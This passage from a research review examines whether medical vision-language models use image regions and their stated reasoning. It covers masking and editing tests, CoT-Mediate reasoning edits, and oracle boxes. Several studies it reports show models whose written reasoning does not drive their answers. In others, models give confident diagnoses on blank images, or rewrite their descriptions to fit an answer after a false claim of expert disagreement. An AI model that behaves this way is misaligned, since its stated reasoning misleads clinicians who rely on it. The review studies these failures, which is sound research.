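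The blank-image test gives better evidence that the finished model's gains came from the image. The model's last training stage was reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and adjusted the internal steps as well as the text. On VQA-RAD, its accuracy was 33.9 points higher with real images than with blank ones, compared with 27.1 points for the version trained only on questions and answers. Subtracting these gaps from the full-image scores shows that accuracy on real images rose from 60.7% in that version to 65.9% in the finished model, while accuracy on blank images changed little, from 33.6% to 32.0%. If the model had only learned better text shortcuts, it should have improved on blank images too. The pattern is the same on PMC-VQA.

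### Whether models admit that the evidence is gone

When a mask hides the only evidence, the best response is to say that the question can't be answered. A model that still gives a diagnosis may be relying on its knowledge of similar cases. Zhu, Zeng and colleagues tested for this in *CRAFT* (September 2026). They kept only questions that a model had answered correctly, covered the relevant region with an enlarged black mask, and told the model that it could answer "unknown".

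| Model | "Unknown" on SLAKE | "Unknown" on HEAL-MedVQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hulu-Med 4B | 37.9% | 78.4% |
| Hulu-Med 7B | 44.1% | 85.1% |
| Hulu-Med 14B | 48.9% | 88.6% |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 22.6% | 81.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 42.4% | 84.7% |

On SLAKE, every model gave a definite answer more than half the time after masking. The InternVL3.5 figure matches 7 answers out of 31, so it may rest on very few questions. The models did much better on HEAL-MedVQA, whose questions are about disease in a particular area. Masking that area may remove more of the evidence than masking does on SLAKE, where the rest of the image can sometimes reveal the answer. A definite answer after masking is therefore not always a fabrication.

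The models may also have been reacting to the black patch itself. When Zhu and colleagues added visual noise to the region instead, Hulu-Med 4B answered "unknown" in only 1.8% of cases at the weakest setting and 11.6% at the strongest. Some of the evidence was probably still visible through the noise, so the model wasn't necessarily wrong to answer more often. Placing a black mask of the same size over an irrelevant area would have helped to show whether the models were reacting to the patch or to the missing evidence, because a model that uses the evidence should still answer in that case.

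The group then switched off six of Hulu-Med 4B's attention heads, small components that pass information between parts of the input. They had chosen these heads because switching them off made "unknown" more likely under a mask. The "unknown" rate on masked SLAKE images rose from 37.9% to 65.2%, compared with 45.5% when they switched off six heads at random. However, accuracy on the unmasked images fell from 100% to 90.7%. It started at 100% because they had kept only questions the model answered correctly.

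The researchers also left the image intact and added a sentence of false evidence to the prompt. On VQA-RAD, Hulu-Med 4B adopted the false answer 33.3% of the time when the sentence came at the start of the prompt and 98.2% when it came just before the answer. They had selected questions on which the model was vulnerable to false evidence, so these rates would be lower on ordinary questions. Position matters for grounded reasoning because a model's own reasoning steps also come just before its answer.

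### Removing the finding by editing

When a black rectangle covers the marked region, the model can detect that something is missing. Repainting the region to look healthy avoids this and changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no". In *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) used such edits to build MedGround-Bench, a benchmark of chest X-ray questions for which the region an expert marked demonstrably affects the model's answer.

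They began with 6,170 findings that had expert boxes, from the ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR datasets. Each became a question of the form "Is there evidence of pleural effusion in the image?" They put the questions to six open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, asking either for a direct answer or for step-by-step reasoning. A question had to pass three filters to stay in the benchmark for a given model:

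1. The model answers the original question correctly.
2. RadEdit, an image generator that can repaint part of an X-ray, removes the finding from the expert's box, and the model changes its answer.
3. RadEdit repaints everything outside the box, once to remove the finding and once to remove any abnormality, and the model keeps its answer both times.

In the effusion example, the model would have to answer "yes" for the original X-ray, "no" once the left costophrenic angle looked sharp, and "yes" again when only the rest of the chest had changed.

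Across the six models, 1,880 direct answers and 2,060 answers with reasoning passed all three filters, for a total of 3,940. That is only about 5% of the answers in each mode. The ImaGenome results show how little a correct answer reveals about its basis:

| Model (May 2026, ImaGenome) | Correct, direct | Passed all filters, direct | Correct, with reasoning | Passed all filters, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
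| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.5% | 7.5% | 60.0% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4% | 3.9% | 44.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemma3-4B | 84.7% | 3.0% | 92.0% | 4.6% |
| Gemma3-12B | 76.5% | 6.9% | 86.0% | 5.6% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 57.9% | 19.9% | 51.5% | 17.6% |
| MedGemma1.5-4B (medical) | 66.3% | 16.1% | 60.6% | 20.3% |

Gemma3-4B gave the most correct answers, but very few of them passed. This is probably because every question asks about a finding that is present, so the correct answer is always "yes". A model that answers "yes" to everything would be 100% correct but never pass the second filter. The two medical models were less accurate than the Gemma3 models but passed far more often.

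Reasoning didn't make correct answers more dependent on the expert's region. Of the correct answers, 10.4% passed the filters when the models answered directly and 9.8% when they reasoned. Pooled across all models and datasets, 49% of direct answers were correct, compared with 57% of answers with reasoning, but this difference could simply mean that the models answered "yes" more often when they reasoned.

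### Whether the model's box shows what drove the answer

Xiong and colleagues then asked each model to draw a box around the evidence for its answer. For questions that passed the filters, the expert's region was known to matter, so an accurate explanation should have pointed to it. The table gives the mean IoU with the expert's region in direct mode for this approach and three others.

| Way of finding the evidence | ImaGenome | VinDr-CXR | PadChest-GR |
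|---|---|---|---|
| The model draws a box | 8.2% | 2.5% | 7.6% |
| The model names the region and MedSAM outlines it | 37.6% | 8.3% | 21.8% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

The models' own boxes located the evidence very poorly. They did worse than gradient-weighted attention, a heatmap method that always covered nearly all of the expert's region because it highlighted so much of the image. The models did much better when they named the region in words and MedSAM, a medical segmentation model, outlined it, which suggests that much of their difficulty was in writing coordinates. The prompt asked for two corners of each box but did not specify a coordinate scale, so misread boxes may also have lowered the scores.

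The models drew these boxes when asked to explain an answer, and the study did not train them to cite boxes while reasoning. The result is therefore weak evidence about models trained on grounded reasoning steps. But it shows that a box can fail to mark the relevant region even when the answer is correct and depends on that region.

MedFocus is the group's own method, and it finds the evidence by masking. It divides the chest into 11 anatomical regions, such as the heart and each lung, and blacks out each one in turn, along with four left-right pairs such as both lungs. It then measures how much less likely the model's original output becomes. For region *c* and an output made up of tokens *y<sub>t</sub>*, the score is

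$$\Delta_c = \sum_t \max\bigl(0,\ \log p(y_t \mid \text{full image}) - \log p(y_t \mid c \text{ masked})\bigr)$$

Each probability also depends on the question and the earlier tokens. MedFocus picks the region with the highest score. If no mask lowers the relative probability, $e^{-\Delta_c}$, below 0.75, MedFocus treats no single region as responsible and marks the whole image.

MedFocus's mean IoU was slightly lower with reasoning than in direct mode. With reasoning, it was 53.0% on ImaGenome, and its scores for the individual models average 10.4% on VinDr-CXR and 27.4% on PadChest-GR. GradCAM++, another heatmap method, fell further on ImaGenome, from 30.5% to 23.7%.

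MedFocus leads on ImaGenome partly because its 11 regions come from that dataset's own anatomical scheme. It does much worse on VinDr-CXR, where a finding may be a small nodule and the closest available region is an entire lung.

Xiong and colleagues also report that MedFocus failed to find a responsible region far less often when the models reasoned, and suggest that reasoning encourages models to use the anatomy. Longer outputs could produce the same result, because the score adds up the drops in likelihood across all tokens and ignores any increases, while the threshold stays the same regardless of length. If each token in a 100-token output becomes 0.3% less likely, the relative probability falls to about 0.74, which is enough to pass the threshold, whereas a one-word answer would need a much larger drop in that word's likelihood.

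To check whether masking any region would have the same effect, the group took part of the benchmark and masked either the region MedFocus had chosen or a box of the same size on the opposite side of the image's center. The average probability of the original answer was 0.22 with the chosen region masked and 0.57 with the control. But the comparison favors MedFocus, because the method had already picked the region whose mask had the largest effect. Choosing the region by masking and then testing it with a realistic edit would be fairer.

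### What the filters leave out

Every finding in MedGround-Bench is real, and the first filter removes every wrong answer. A model that reports effusions in healthy chests could therefore do well on it if it also responds to the edits.

The filters also discard about 90% of the correct answers, and it isn't clear what those answers were based on. Some were probably guesses. Others may have relied on evidence both inside and outside the box, such as an enlarged heart in a patient with an effusion, so that removing either part alone did not change the answer. The edit may also have left some of the finding visible. An answer can therefore fail a filter even if the model used the expert's region, or pass even if the model also used other information.

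Questions about extensive findings were more likely to pass. On ImaGenome, questions whose evidence covered more than two anatomical regions made up 27.8% of the original set but 44.7% of those that passed. This favors methods that mark large areas and leaves fewer of the small findings that models have most trouble locating. Each model is also scored on its own set of questions, so a higher IoU for one model may partly reflect easier targets.

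Researchers could test grounded reasoning more directly by applying the same edits to the boxes that a model cites in its steps. If the model boxes the left costophrenic angle and calls it blunted, repainting that box to remove the blunting should change both the description and the answer, while repainting an equally large area elsewhere should change neither. If the model boxes a normal heart and calls it enlarged, there is no abnormality to remove, but researchers can still mask the heart or replace it with another normal one. If the model still reports an enlarged heart when the heart is masked, it is not getting that finding from the region it cites.

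## Testing whether the stated steps drive the answer

A model might determine its answer while processing an X-ray, then write reasoning that has no effect on that answer. To test for this, researchers leave the image unchanged, edit one detail in the model's reasoning, and check whether the answer changes to the one the edited reasoning implies.

In the pleural effusion example, the model wrote that the left costophrenic angle is blunted and answered "yes". A researcher could change "blunted" to "sharp" and let the model continue. If the answer depends on that step, it should change to "no".

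Tests that alter the stated reasoning began with text-only models. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023) describes making the change before the model answers, and treats a different answer as a sign that the model isn't ignoring the reasoning. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret. In an example from *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the step "5 + 3 = 8" in an arithmetic problem becomes "5 + 7 = 12". The model may carry the 12 forward, ignore it and write 8, or correct the 7 back to the 3 given in the problem. The last two lead to the same answer, although a model that corrects the step has clearly read it. Researchers can tell them apart only if the model can write more before answering.

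### CoT-Mediate

Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, ran this test on two medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma-4B. Each answered 1,000 VQA-RAD questions, of which about half were closed, and the main results cover only the closed ones. The procedure, called CoT-Mediate, has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning and an answer.
2. GPT-4o-mini changes one clinical detail in the reasoning, such as the side, size or presence of a finding, and states the answer that the edited text implies.
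3. The researchers keep only the questions on which this implied answer differs from the model's own.
4. They give the edited reasoning back to the model and record its new answer.

The model received the edited reasoning in two ways. In re-prompting, the edited text appeared in a new prompt as "Evidence", with an instruction to base the answer only on that text. In prefix-forcing, the edited text replaced the model's own reasoning, and the model wrote only the answer, as if it had just finished reasoning.

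| Outcome | LLaVA-Med, re-prompting | LLaVA-Med, prefix-forcing | MedGemma, re-prompting | MedGemma, prefix-forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer moved to the implied one ("faithful mediation") | 33.3% | 73.5% | 55.9% | 61.6% |
| Answer stayed the same ("decoupled") | 63.7% | 23.8% | 44.1% | 38.4% |
| Anything else ("reactive-incoherent") | 3.0% | 2.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Questions | 463 | 479 | 388 | 406 |

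On questions that qualified under both methods, prefix-forcing raised the share of edits that the model's answer followed by 39.8 percentage points for LLaVA-Med (95% confidence interval 35.2 to 44.6) and by 4.9 points for MedGemma (0.3 to 9.3). LLaVA-Med therefore looks mostly faithful under prefix-forcing but mostly unfaithful under the other method.

Prefix-forcing is closer to how a model normally reasons, and by that test both models followed their stated reasoning on most questions. But LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged only 10.7 words, for example "the cardiac silhouette appears to be enlarged in the image". If the question was whether the heart is enlarged, that sentence already contains the answer, so following an edit to it is weak evidence of how the model treats longer chains of steps. MedGemma's reasoning was longer, averaging 29.5 words. Prefix-forcing also gave neither model a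 chance to correct the edit before answering.

The three outcomes are less informative on yes-or-no questions, because any changed answer matches the one the edit implies. A model that changed its answers at random would get credit for following the edits, so the researchers needed controls.

### Ruling out deference

A model may also follow the edited text because it follows whatever is in the prompt. Bhowal and colleagues tested this by re-prompting with different instructions, images and stated sources for the text. The table shows how often the answer differed from the one the model gave when its prompt presented its original reasoning as evidence.

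| What the model received | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded text with no clinical change | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Edited text, with the instruction to rely on it | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| The same, with a gray image | 38.7% | 68.3% |
| Edited text without the instruction | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| The same, as "your own earlier finding" | 18.4% | 45.9% |
| The same, as "a senior radiologist's note" | 26.8% | 46.1% |
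| The same, as "a medical student's note" | 25.3% | 42.5% |

Rewording rarely changed an answer, so random instability can't explain the results. The rates were similarly low under prefix-forcing (3.3% and 0.5%). A better control would change a clinical detail irrelevant to the question, since a model that uses its reasoning should keep its answer.

Deference explains part of MedGemma's score. Without the instruction to rely on the text, MedGemma changed its answer 9 points less often, which would widen its gap between re-prompting and prefix-forcing from 5 points to about 15. The instruction had no clear effect on LLaVA-Med.

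For LLaVA-Med, the stated source of the text mattered more. Bhowal and colleagues attribute this entirely to the "your own earlier finding" label, which had the largest effect. However, the radiologist and student labels also lowered adoption of the implied answer by 11 to 13 points, so naming any source seems to have made the text less persuasive. LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer 16.0% of the time when told it had written the text, but 73.5% of the time when the text replaced its reasoning (prefix-forcing). Prefix-forcing is therefore the better test of a model's reasoning where possible, but it requires direct access to the model.

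The gray-image result is the most worrying for LLaVA-Med. The model had no usable image, text that contradicted its earlier answer, and an instruction to rely on that text, yet it kept its earlier answer on about 61% of questions. Those answers probably came from the wording of the question or a bias toward one answer. Bhowal and colleagues interpret the small effect of removing the image as a sign that LLaVA-Med retains more visual information than MedGemma, but it could equally mean that the image contributed little in the first place.

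### Edits to left and right

The models followed some kinds of edit much more often than others. The table shows how often the answer moved to the implied one.

| Detail changed | LLaVA-Med, re-prompting | LLaVA-Med, prefix-forcing | MedGemma, re-prompting | MedGemma, prefix-forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence or absence | 42.4% | 86.0% | 71.9% | 74.3% |
| Size | 17.5% | 72.5% | 44.8% | 63.5% |
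| Diagnosis | 23.1% | 65.4% | 66.7% | 56.2% |
| Severity | 12.5% | 66.7% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Location | 28.6% | 54.5% | 47.2% | 42.1% |
| Density | 23.5% | 47.1% | 36.7% | 38.5% |
| Left or right | 3.4% | 17.2% | 26.3% | 47.4% |

Both models usually followed edits that added or removed a finding. Edits that swapped left and right had the least effect in three of the four columns. Bhowal and colleagues say this was true in all four, but under prefix-forcing MedGemma followed edits to density and location even less often. The left-right results come from only 29 questions for LLaVA-Med and 38 for MedGemma, and some of the other groups are even smaller.

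A bounding box also specifies a location, so if changing "left" to "right" in the written reasoning rarely changes the answer, changing the box's coordinates may not either.

### Why following a step is double-edged

When a model follows an edited reasoning step, the step affects the answer, so a false step can produce a false answer. CoT-Mediate re-prompted MedGemma with its own reasoning on yes-or-no questions. Accuracy was 71.8% with the unedited reasoning and 47.6% with the edited reasoning, because 172 of 374 correct answers became wrong and only 46 wrong answers became right. LLaVA-Med followed fewer edits, and its accuracy fell less, from 57.9% to 52.0%. Both models were instructed to rely on the text, which accounts for some of the lost accuracy.

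A simplified formula shows when following the steps is an advantage. Let *f* be the share of questions on which the answer follows the written steps, *s* the accuracy of the answers those steps imply, and *d* the accuracy when the model ignores them. Then

$$\text{Accuracy} = f s + (1-f)d$$

Suppose *d*, the model's accuracy when it doesn't use its stated steps, is 70%. If the steps imply the right answer only 60% of the time, raising *f*, the share of answers that follow the steps, from 30% to 90% lowers overall accuracy from 67% to 61%. If the steps imply the right answer 80% of the time, the same change raises accuracy from 73% to 79%. Making a model more faithful to its reasoning therefore improves accuracy only if the reasoning is right more often than whatever the model would otherwise use.

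*Visual CoT Makes VLMs Smarter but More Fragile* (2025) found the same trade-off in models that reason with boxes. These models were more accurate than standard ones on general images but lost more accuracy when the researchers degraded the input. The paper attributes the larger loss to errors in the intermediate boxes carrying through to the answer.

### Misleading cues and challenges

Some studies change the model's input instead of its reasoning steps. Bhowal and colleagues describe one by Moll and colleagues (2025), *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations*. It added a cue to chest X-ray questions, either a false opinion from a radiologist, a leaked answer or a bounding box, and checked whether the model's explanation mentioned the cue. According to Bhowal and colleagues, text cues changed the explanations more than image cues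 did, and accurate answers did not reliably come with good explanations.

This test can show that an explanation is incomplete. If drawing a box on the X-ray changes the answer to "yes", but the model writes only about a blunted angle, its explanation leaves out the box's influence. The test doesn't show whether the steps the model wrote affected the answer. The researchers also added the boxes as cues, so the test doesn't examine boxes the model produces as part of its own reasoning.

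A model may also defend an answer more firmly when it has seen the evidence. In *Conviction Without Evidence*, Felizzi, Causio and colleagues (2026) tested this on 60 image questions from the Italian state medical examination. An unnamed frontier model answered each question once with the real image and once with a blank one. The researchers then challenged each answer, either by asking whether the model was sure or by claiming that three specialists agreed on a different option.

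| First challenge | Changed answer, real image | Changed answer, blank image |
|---|---|---|
| "Are you sure?" (56 questions) | 62.5% | 51.8% |
| Three specialists disagree (54 questions) | 94.4% | 98.1% |

How firmly the model held to its answers was not a guide to whether it had seen the image. Under simple doubt, its answers were, if anything, less stable with the real image, though the difference could be due to chance. After the claim about specialists, the model changed almost all its answers, which left little room for a difference to show. A second model was much firmer, but its firmness was also similar with and without the image. On 38 questions, it changed 34.2% of its answers with the image and 36.8% without.

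The main model consistently answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly with or without the image, and just four only with the image. This weakens the comparison, because many of the "real image" answers may have relied on the text too. On those four questions, the model gave up its correct answer at the first challenge every time, but four questions are too few to support a conclusion.

Comments about the image were no more reliable. The model's responses to 35 questions included a note that the image was blank, but 29 of those responses still gave a confident answer.

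One transcript also shows a description changing to fit a new answer. The model correctly described tense blisters in a photograph and diagnosed bullous pemphigoid. After the claim about the specialists, it described the same blisters as rupturing and switched to pemphigus vulgaris, which fits that description. When a step supports the answer, the model may therefore have written the step to fit the answer.

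### Moving the box

The editing test also works on boxes. Suppose the question is whether there is an effusion, and the model writes "In the region (700, 700, 880, 880), the costophrenic angle is blunted." The researcher deletes everything after the coordinates and changes the coordinates to (120, 700, 300, 880), which cover the healthy right angle. The model continues from there, and the researcher records its new description and answer.

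The sentence containing the box should not name the location. If it began "The left costophrenic angle", the model could ignore the new coordinates and still describe the correct place. The researcher should also rerun the model with the original box, to measure how often the output changes by chance, and with a box shifted by only a few pixels, which should make no difference.

The table gives invented results for 100 questions. In each one, the original box contains the finding and the new box contains healthy tissue.

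| Description after the move | Answer after the move | Cases | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes to healthy | Changes to "no" | 30 | The box guides the description, and the answer follows |
| Changes to healthy | Stays "yes" | 15 | The box guides the description, but the answer comes from elsewhere |
| Still reports the finding | Stays "yes" | 40 | The model ignores the coordinates |
| Still reports the finding | Changes to "no" | 5 | The edit disrupts the model without informing it |
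| Model rejects or redraws the box | Stays "yes" | 10 | The model checks the box against the image |

The 45 cases in which the model still reports the finding weaken the argument for grounded steps the most. The model described disease inside a box of healthy tissue, so tying the step to a location did not stop it from inventing a finding there. The 15 cases in the second row are less clear, because the model may have found the effusion elsewhere in the image and answered correctly. In the first row, the answer followed the box, but this led the model to miss a real effusion.

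### Box tests on general images

Yan, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Where and Why is Grounded Reasoning Useful?*, came closest to this procedure, using general images. They explain that editing the coordinates after the reasoning is complete isn't enough, because the model may already have used two positions to write "A is to the left of B", and the edit would leave that sentence unchanged. They therefore replaced every coordinate with a random one as the model wrote it, so that all later text depended on the false location.

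The accuracy of four existing models changed by less than one point in either direction on three tests of spatial reasoning and perception. On a counting test, two of them lost about three points. Because these are changes in average accuracy, answers that became correct could have offset others that became wrong, so it would help to know how many individual answers changed.

The effect of random coordinates depended on how coordinates appeared in the training text. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on reasoning that included phrases such as "Let's look at" before a coordinate, random coordinates lowered its scores on the four tests by 2.5 to 4.2 points. When the training text simply added coordinates after the names of objects, they lowered its scores by 0.2 to 2.4 points.

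The model that relied on coordinates did significantly better than a version trained on text-only reasoning on both counting tests (by 3.6 and 2.6 points), but on none of the nine other tests. Yan and colleagues suggest that coordinates help mainly with things that are hard to name. When a model had to trace unlabeled wires, it scored 69.3% with coordinates and 24.4% with text alone, but text alone did better once the researchers added labels. If this carries over to medicine, boxes should help more with telling apart a dozen similar nodules than with referring to the left costophrenic angle, which already has a name.

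Some models also crop the region and feed it back in. In *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025) replaced these crops with the wrong part of the image. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large photographs, this lowered the accuracy of one such model, DeepEyes, by only 1.05 points, whereas inserting mistakes into its written reasoning lowered it by 13.09. But they left the written reasoning unchanged when they replaced the crops, so it could still contain what the correct crop had shown, a problem Yan and colleagues avoided. *VGR* (2025) reports a substantial drop in accuracy when its model received image features from a random region, so some models do depend on the image features from the selected region.

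### The missing medical test

Searches of the preprint server arXiv up to December 2026 found no medical study that moves a box in a model's own reasoning and lets the model continue. The searches did not cover PubMed, so one may exist elsewhere.

A few medical studies come close to testing this, but they altered the prompt rather than the model's own reasoning. In their 2026 work on medical chain of thought, Wu and colleagues put a wrong region and a wrong description into the prompt together, and accuracy fell. Because they changed both, the result doesn't show whether the box or the description caused the drop. Accuracy also fell when Hao and colleagues supplied random boxes in the prompt. CoT-Mediate shows that a model can treat supplied text very differently from text put in place of its own reasoning.

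*Think Before You Locate* (Dukre, Kolli and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite direction, whether reasoning affects the box. Its 4-billion-parameter model compares several medical images, writes its reasoning, and then draws a box. The model's mean IoU was 75.0% with its own reasoning, 72.0% with none, and 62.8% with reasoning from a different task. The text clearly affected the box, but reasoning about the wrong task is unusual input, so it may have confused the model in other ways. The experiment did not test whether a box affects the answer.

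Chen, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *UniReason-Med*, report a strong correlation (*r* = 0.83) between how well their medical model's boxes overlap the correct regions and whether its answers are right. Moving a box and checking whether the answer changes would give stronger evidence that the model uses its boxes. Large, obvious lesions are easier both to box and to diagnose, so overlap and accuracy could be correlated even if the model never used its boxes.

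## What happens when the correct region is supplied

An oracle box is the expert's correct box, given to the model in place of its own. Bad localization then can't cause a wrong answer, so the test shows how much a model could gain from perfect localization.

Two 2026 studies gave models the correct box on SLAKE and got opposite results. Chen and colleagues cropped the image to the box, and accuracy fell. In *Better Eyes, Better Thoughts*, Wu and colleagues kept the whole image and wrote the box into the prompt, and accuracy rose for most models. Both studies supplied the box and measured accuracy rather than fabricated findings, so they are only indirect evidence about whether models that write their own boxes hallucinate less.

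### Cropping to the correct box

Chen and colleagues cropped the image for 589 of the 1,061 SLAKE test questions, those about organs, abnormalities, positions and sizes. Questions about the image as a whole, such as the type of scan, kept the full image. These are the results for the closed questions among the 589:

| Model (July 2026) | Full image | Cropped to the correct box | Change in points |
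|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.8% | 66.8% | −18.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78.3% | 66.8% | −11.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.7% | 64.3% | −8.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.9% | 59.9% | −0.9 |

Scores on open questions also fell for all four models, by 3.7 to 8.6 points.

Chen and colleagues blame the loss of context, which is plausible. Radiologists usually call a heart enlarged if it is wider than about half the chest, but a crop around the heart removes the chest walls needed for that comparison. A crop of one kidney may not show which side of the body it came from.

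The crop also narrowed the range of the models' scores from 24 points with the full image to 7. GPT-5.1's score may have dropped so little because the model was making little use of the rest of the image. Asking the same questions with a blank image would show how much of the remaining 60–67% depended on the crop.

The group also had each model crop the image to the box it had drawn. On all the closed SLAKE questions, accuracy fell from 80.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5.5, from 75.1% to 63.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 70.0% to 61.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, while GPT-5.1 rose slightly, from 58.1% to 59.3%. Because the models' boxes were inaccurate, the drops could have come from bad boxes, from cropping, or from both. The oracle test shows that cropping lowers accuracy even when the box is correct. Chen and colleagues conclude that better boxes would not fix a system that answers from the crop alone,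 and they recommend highlighting the region while keeping the rest of the image.

An earlier version of their paper concluded the opposite. Correct crops raised closed-question accuracy from 66.9% to 71.2% for a Qwen model, from 49.7% to 54.2% for a GLM model and from 39.0% to 44.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The group later found that its program had recorded failed requests as empty answers. When they reran Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 70.0% with the full image, so the earlier baseline of 39.0% was far too low. The revised oracle test leaves out the Qwen and GLM models, whose gains remain unexplained. Citations of this paper as evidence that correct boxes help may refer to the earlier version.

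### Reasoning without a box

Before supplying any boxes, Wu and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps with medical questions. They gave seven models questions from VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA, PMC-VQA and OmniMedVQA, which covers many types of medical image. One prompt asked for a single word or phrase, and the other asked the model to reason step by step before answering. The table shows average accuracy over the five datasets.

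| Model (March 2026) | Direct answering | Chain of thought | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 62.4% | 59.1% | −3.3 |
| InternVL3-8B | 63.2% | 58.2% | −5.0 |
| Lingshu-7B (medical) | 70.4% | 61.9% | −8.5 |
| Hulu-Med-7B (medical) | 76.4% | 62.1% | −14.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.1% | 67.0% | −5.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.5% | 46.2% | −4.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 58.4% | 57.0% | −1.4 |

Chain of thought scored lower in 34 of the 35 combinations of model and dataset. The exception was InternVL3 on PathVQA, where it scored higher by less than 0.1 points. On five general benchmarks, by contrast, reasoning improved Qwen3-VL's accuracy.

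Wu and colleagues attribute the losses to early misreadings of the image that carry through the reasoning. To test this, they blurred the images in OmniMedVQA, and accuracy fell more steeply with chain of thought than with direct answering. The same happened when they removed the image or replaced it with a black one. They suspect direct answering held up better because it relied more on the text. Alternatively, a reasoning model may be more likely to notice that the image is black and decline to answer.

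The prompts may also explain part of the gap. The direct prompt asked for a word or phrase, the form of many reference answers, while the reasoning prompt set no limit on the length of the final answer. A correct but wordy answer might have been marked wrong. Hulu-Med had the largest loss on SLAKE, from 87.4% to 63.2%, and a medical model may have been trained heavily on short answers to questions like these. A prompt asking for step-by-step reasoning followed by a single word or phrase would have tested this explanation.

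### Adding the correct box to the prompt

Wu and colleagues then supplied the correct box as text, but only on SLAKE, the one dataset of the five with expert boxes. In a separate condition they supplied an image description written by what they call an expert-level model, and in another they supplied both.

| Accuracy on SLAKE (March 2026) | No help | Box | Description | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
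| Qwen3-VL-8B, direct | 71.91% | 77.95% | 82.00% | 84.35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, chain of thought | 66.16% | 76.15% | 81.24% | 84.45% |
| InternVL3-8B, direct | 73.99% | 78.29% | 82.00% | 85.11% |
| InternVL3-8B, chain of thought | 68.71% | 75.68% | 80.02% | 85.29% |
| Lingshu-7B, direct | 82.00% | 84.07% | 82.37% | 85.57% |
| Lingshu-7B, chain of thought | 75.77% | 82.75% | 78.51% | 85.77% |
| Hulu-Med-7B, direct | 87.37% | 87.28% | 87.56% | 88.50% |
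| Hulu-Med-7B, chain of thought | 63.24% | 72.29% | 71.82% | 77.85% |

Supplying the correct box helped chain of thought more than direct answering in every model. It added 7 to 10 points to chain of thought but at most 6 to direct answering, and it did not improve Hulu-Med's direct answers. This is consistent with the idea that poor perception harms chain of thought more than direct answering, but chain of thought also started with lower scores and had more room to improve.

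Direct answering still scored higher in all four models when the box was the only help, by 1.3 to 2.6 points in three of them and by 15 points in Hulu-Med.

For Qwen3-VL, InternVL3 and Lingshu, chain of thought with a box beat direct answering without one, but direct answering with the box worked better than both. A paper that reported only the first two conditions would misleadingly make grounded reasoning look like an improvement.

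With both the box and the description, chain of thought moved ahead in the same three models, which Wu and colleagues describe as a reversal. But the leads are only 0.10 to 0.20 percentage points. The reported percentages are consistent with a test set of 1,061 questions, where such a lead amounts to one or two questions, so it would be more accurate to call the result a tie.

The description is also a much bigger hint than the box. Liu and colleagues, who built the VGMED dataset, distinguish between not knowing what to look for and not being able to find or interpret it in the image. A correct box helps only with finding it, whereas a description can identify what is there and may contain the answer. The gains from descriptions are therefore weak evidence of what boxes can do.

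When Wu and colleagues supplied a wrong region and a wrong description together, chain-of-thought accuracy fell sharply, but the wrong description alone could explain the drop. The random-box test by Hao and colleagues better isolates the effect of wrong boxes because only the boxes were wrong.

### Why the two studies disagree

Chen and colleagues did not test their explanation that cropping removes necessary context. As they argue, using the correct box rules out localization error, but it doesn't rule out other causes, such as the unfamiliar look of a cropped image.

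Better evidence comes from an older experiment that gave the same model the same regions in different ways. In *Targeted Visual Prompting for Medical Visual Question Answering*, Tascon-Morales, Márquez-Neila and Sznitman (2024) trained a model on questions such as "Are there hard exudates [fatty deposits in the retina] in this region?" They trained a separate version for each way of presenting the region, using retinal photographs and images from two kinds of surgery.

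| What the model received | Retina | Gastrointestinal surgery | Cataract surgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image, region not marked | 57.3% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Full image, coordinates in the question | 62.1% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| Region only | 86.5% | 85.5% | 90.9% |
| Full image, region outlined | 86.9% | 91.3% | 95.4% |
| Surroundings only, region hidden | 88.1% | 91.8% | 95.2% |
| Outlined image and separate crop | 90.3% | 92.6% | 95.5% |

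On the surgical images, outlining the region in the full image beat showing only the crop by about 5 points, which supports the explanation that cropping removes useful context. On the retinal images, the difference was only 0.3 points. Giving the model both the outlined image and the crop worked best on all three datasets, so a crop can still help if the model also has the full image.

Giving the coordinates in the question worked far worse than any other way of marking the region, the reverse of what comparing Chen and colleagues with Wu and colleagues would suggest. Tascon-Morales and colleagues suspect that their model, built on Llama 2, couldn't match the numbers to places in the image. The gains with Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 suggest that newer models can do this better, but writing the box as text is not always the better method.

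*Localized Questions in Medical Visual Question Answering* (2023) used an even older model, but it kept the region's size and position unchanged by blacking out everything else instead of enlarging the region. Accuracy on questions about retinal regions was 81.5% with the surroundings blacked out, compared with 83.5% when the model saw the full image with the region outlined. That two-point drop is far smaller than the 18 points GPT-5.5 lost in Chen and colleagues' test. The questions and models are too different for a direct comparison, but part of GPT-5.5's loss may have come from the change in size and position.

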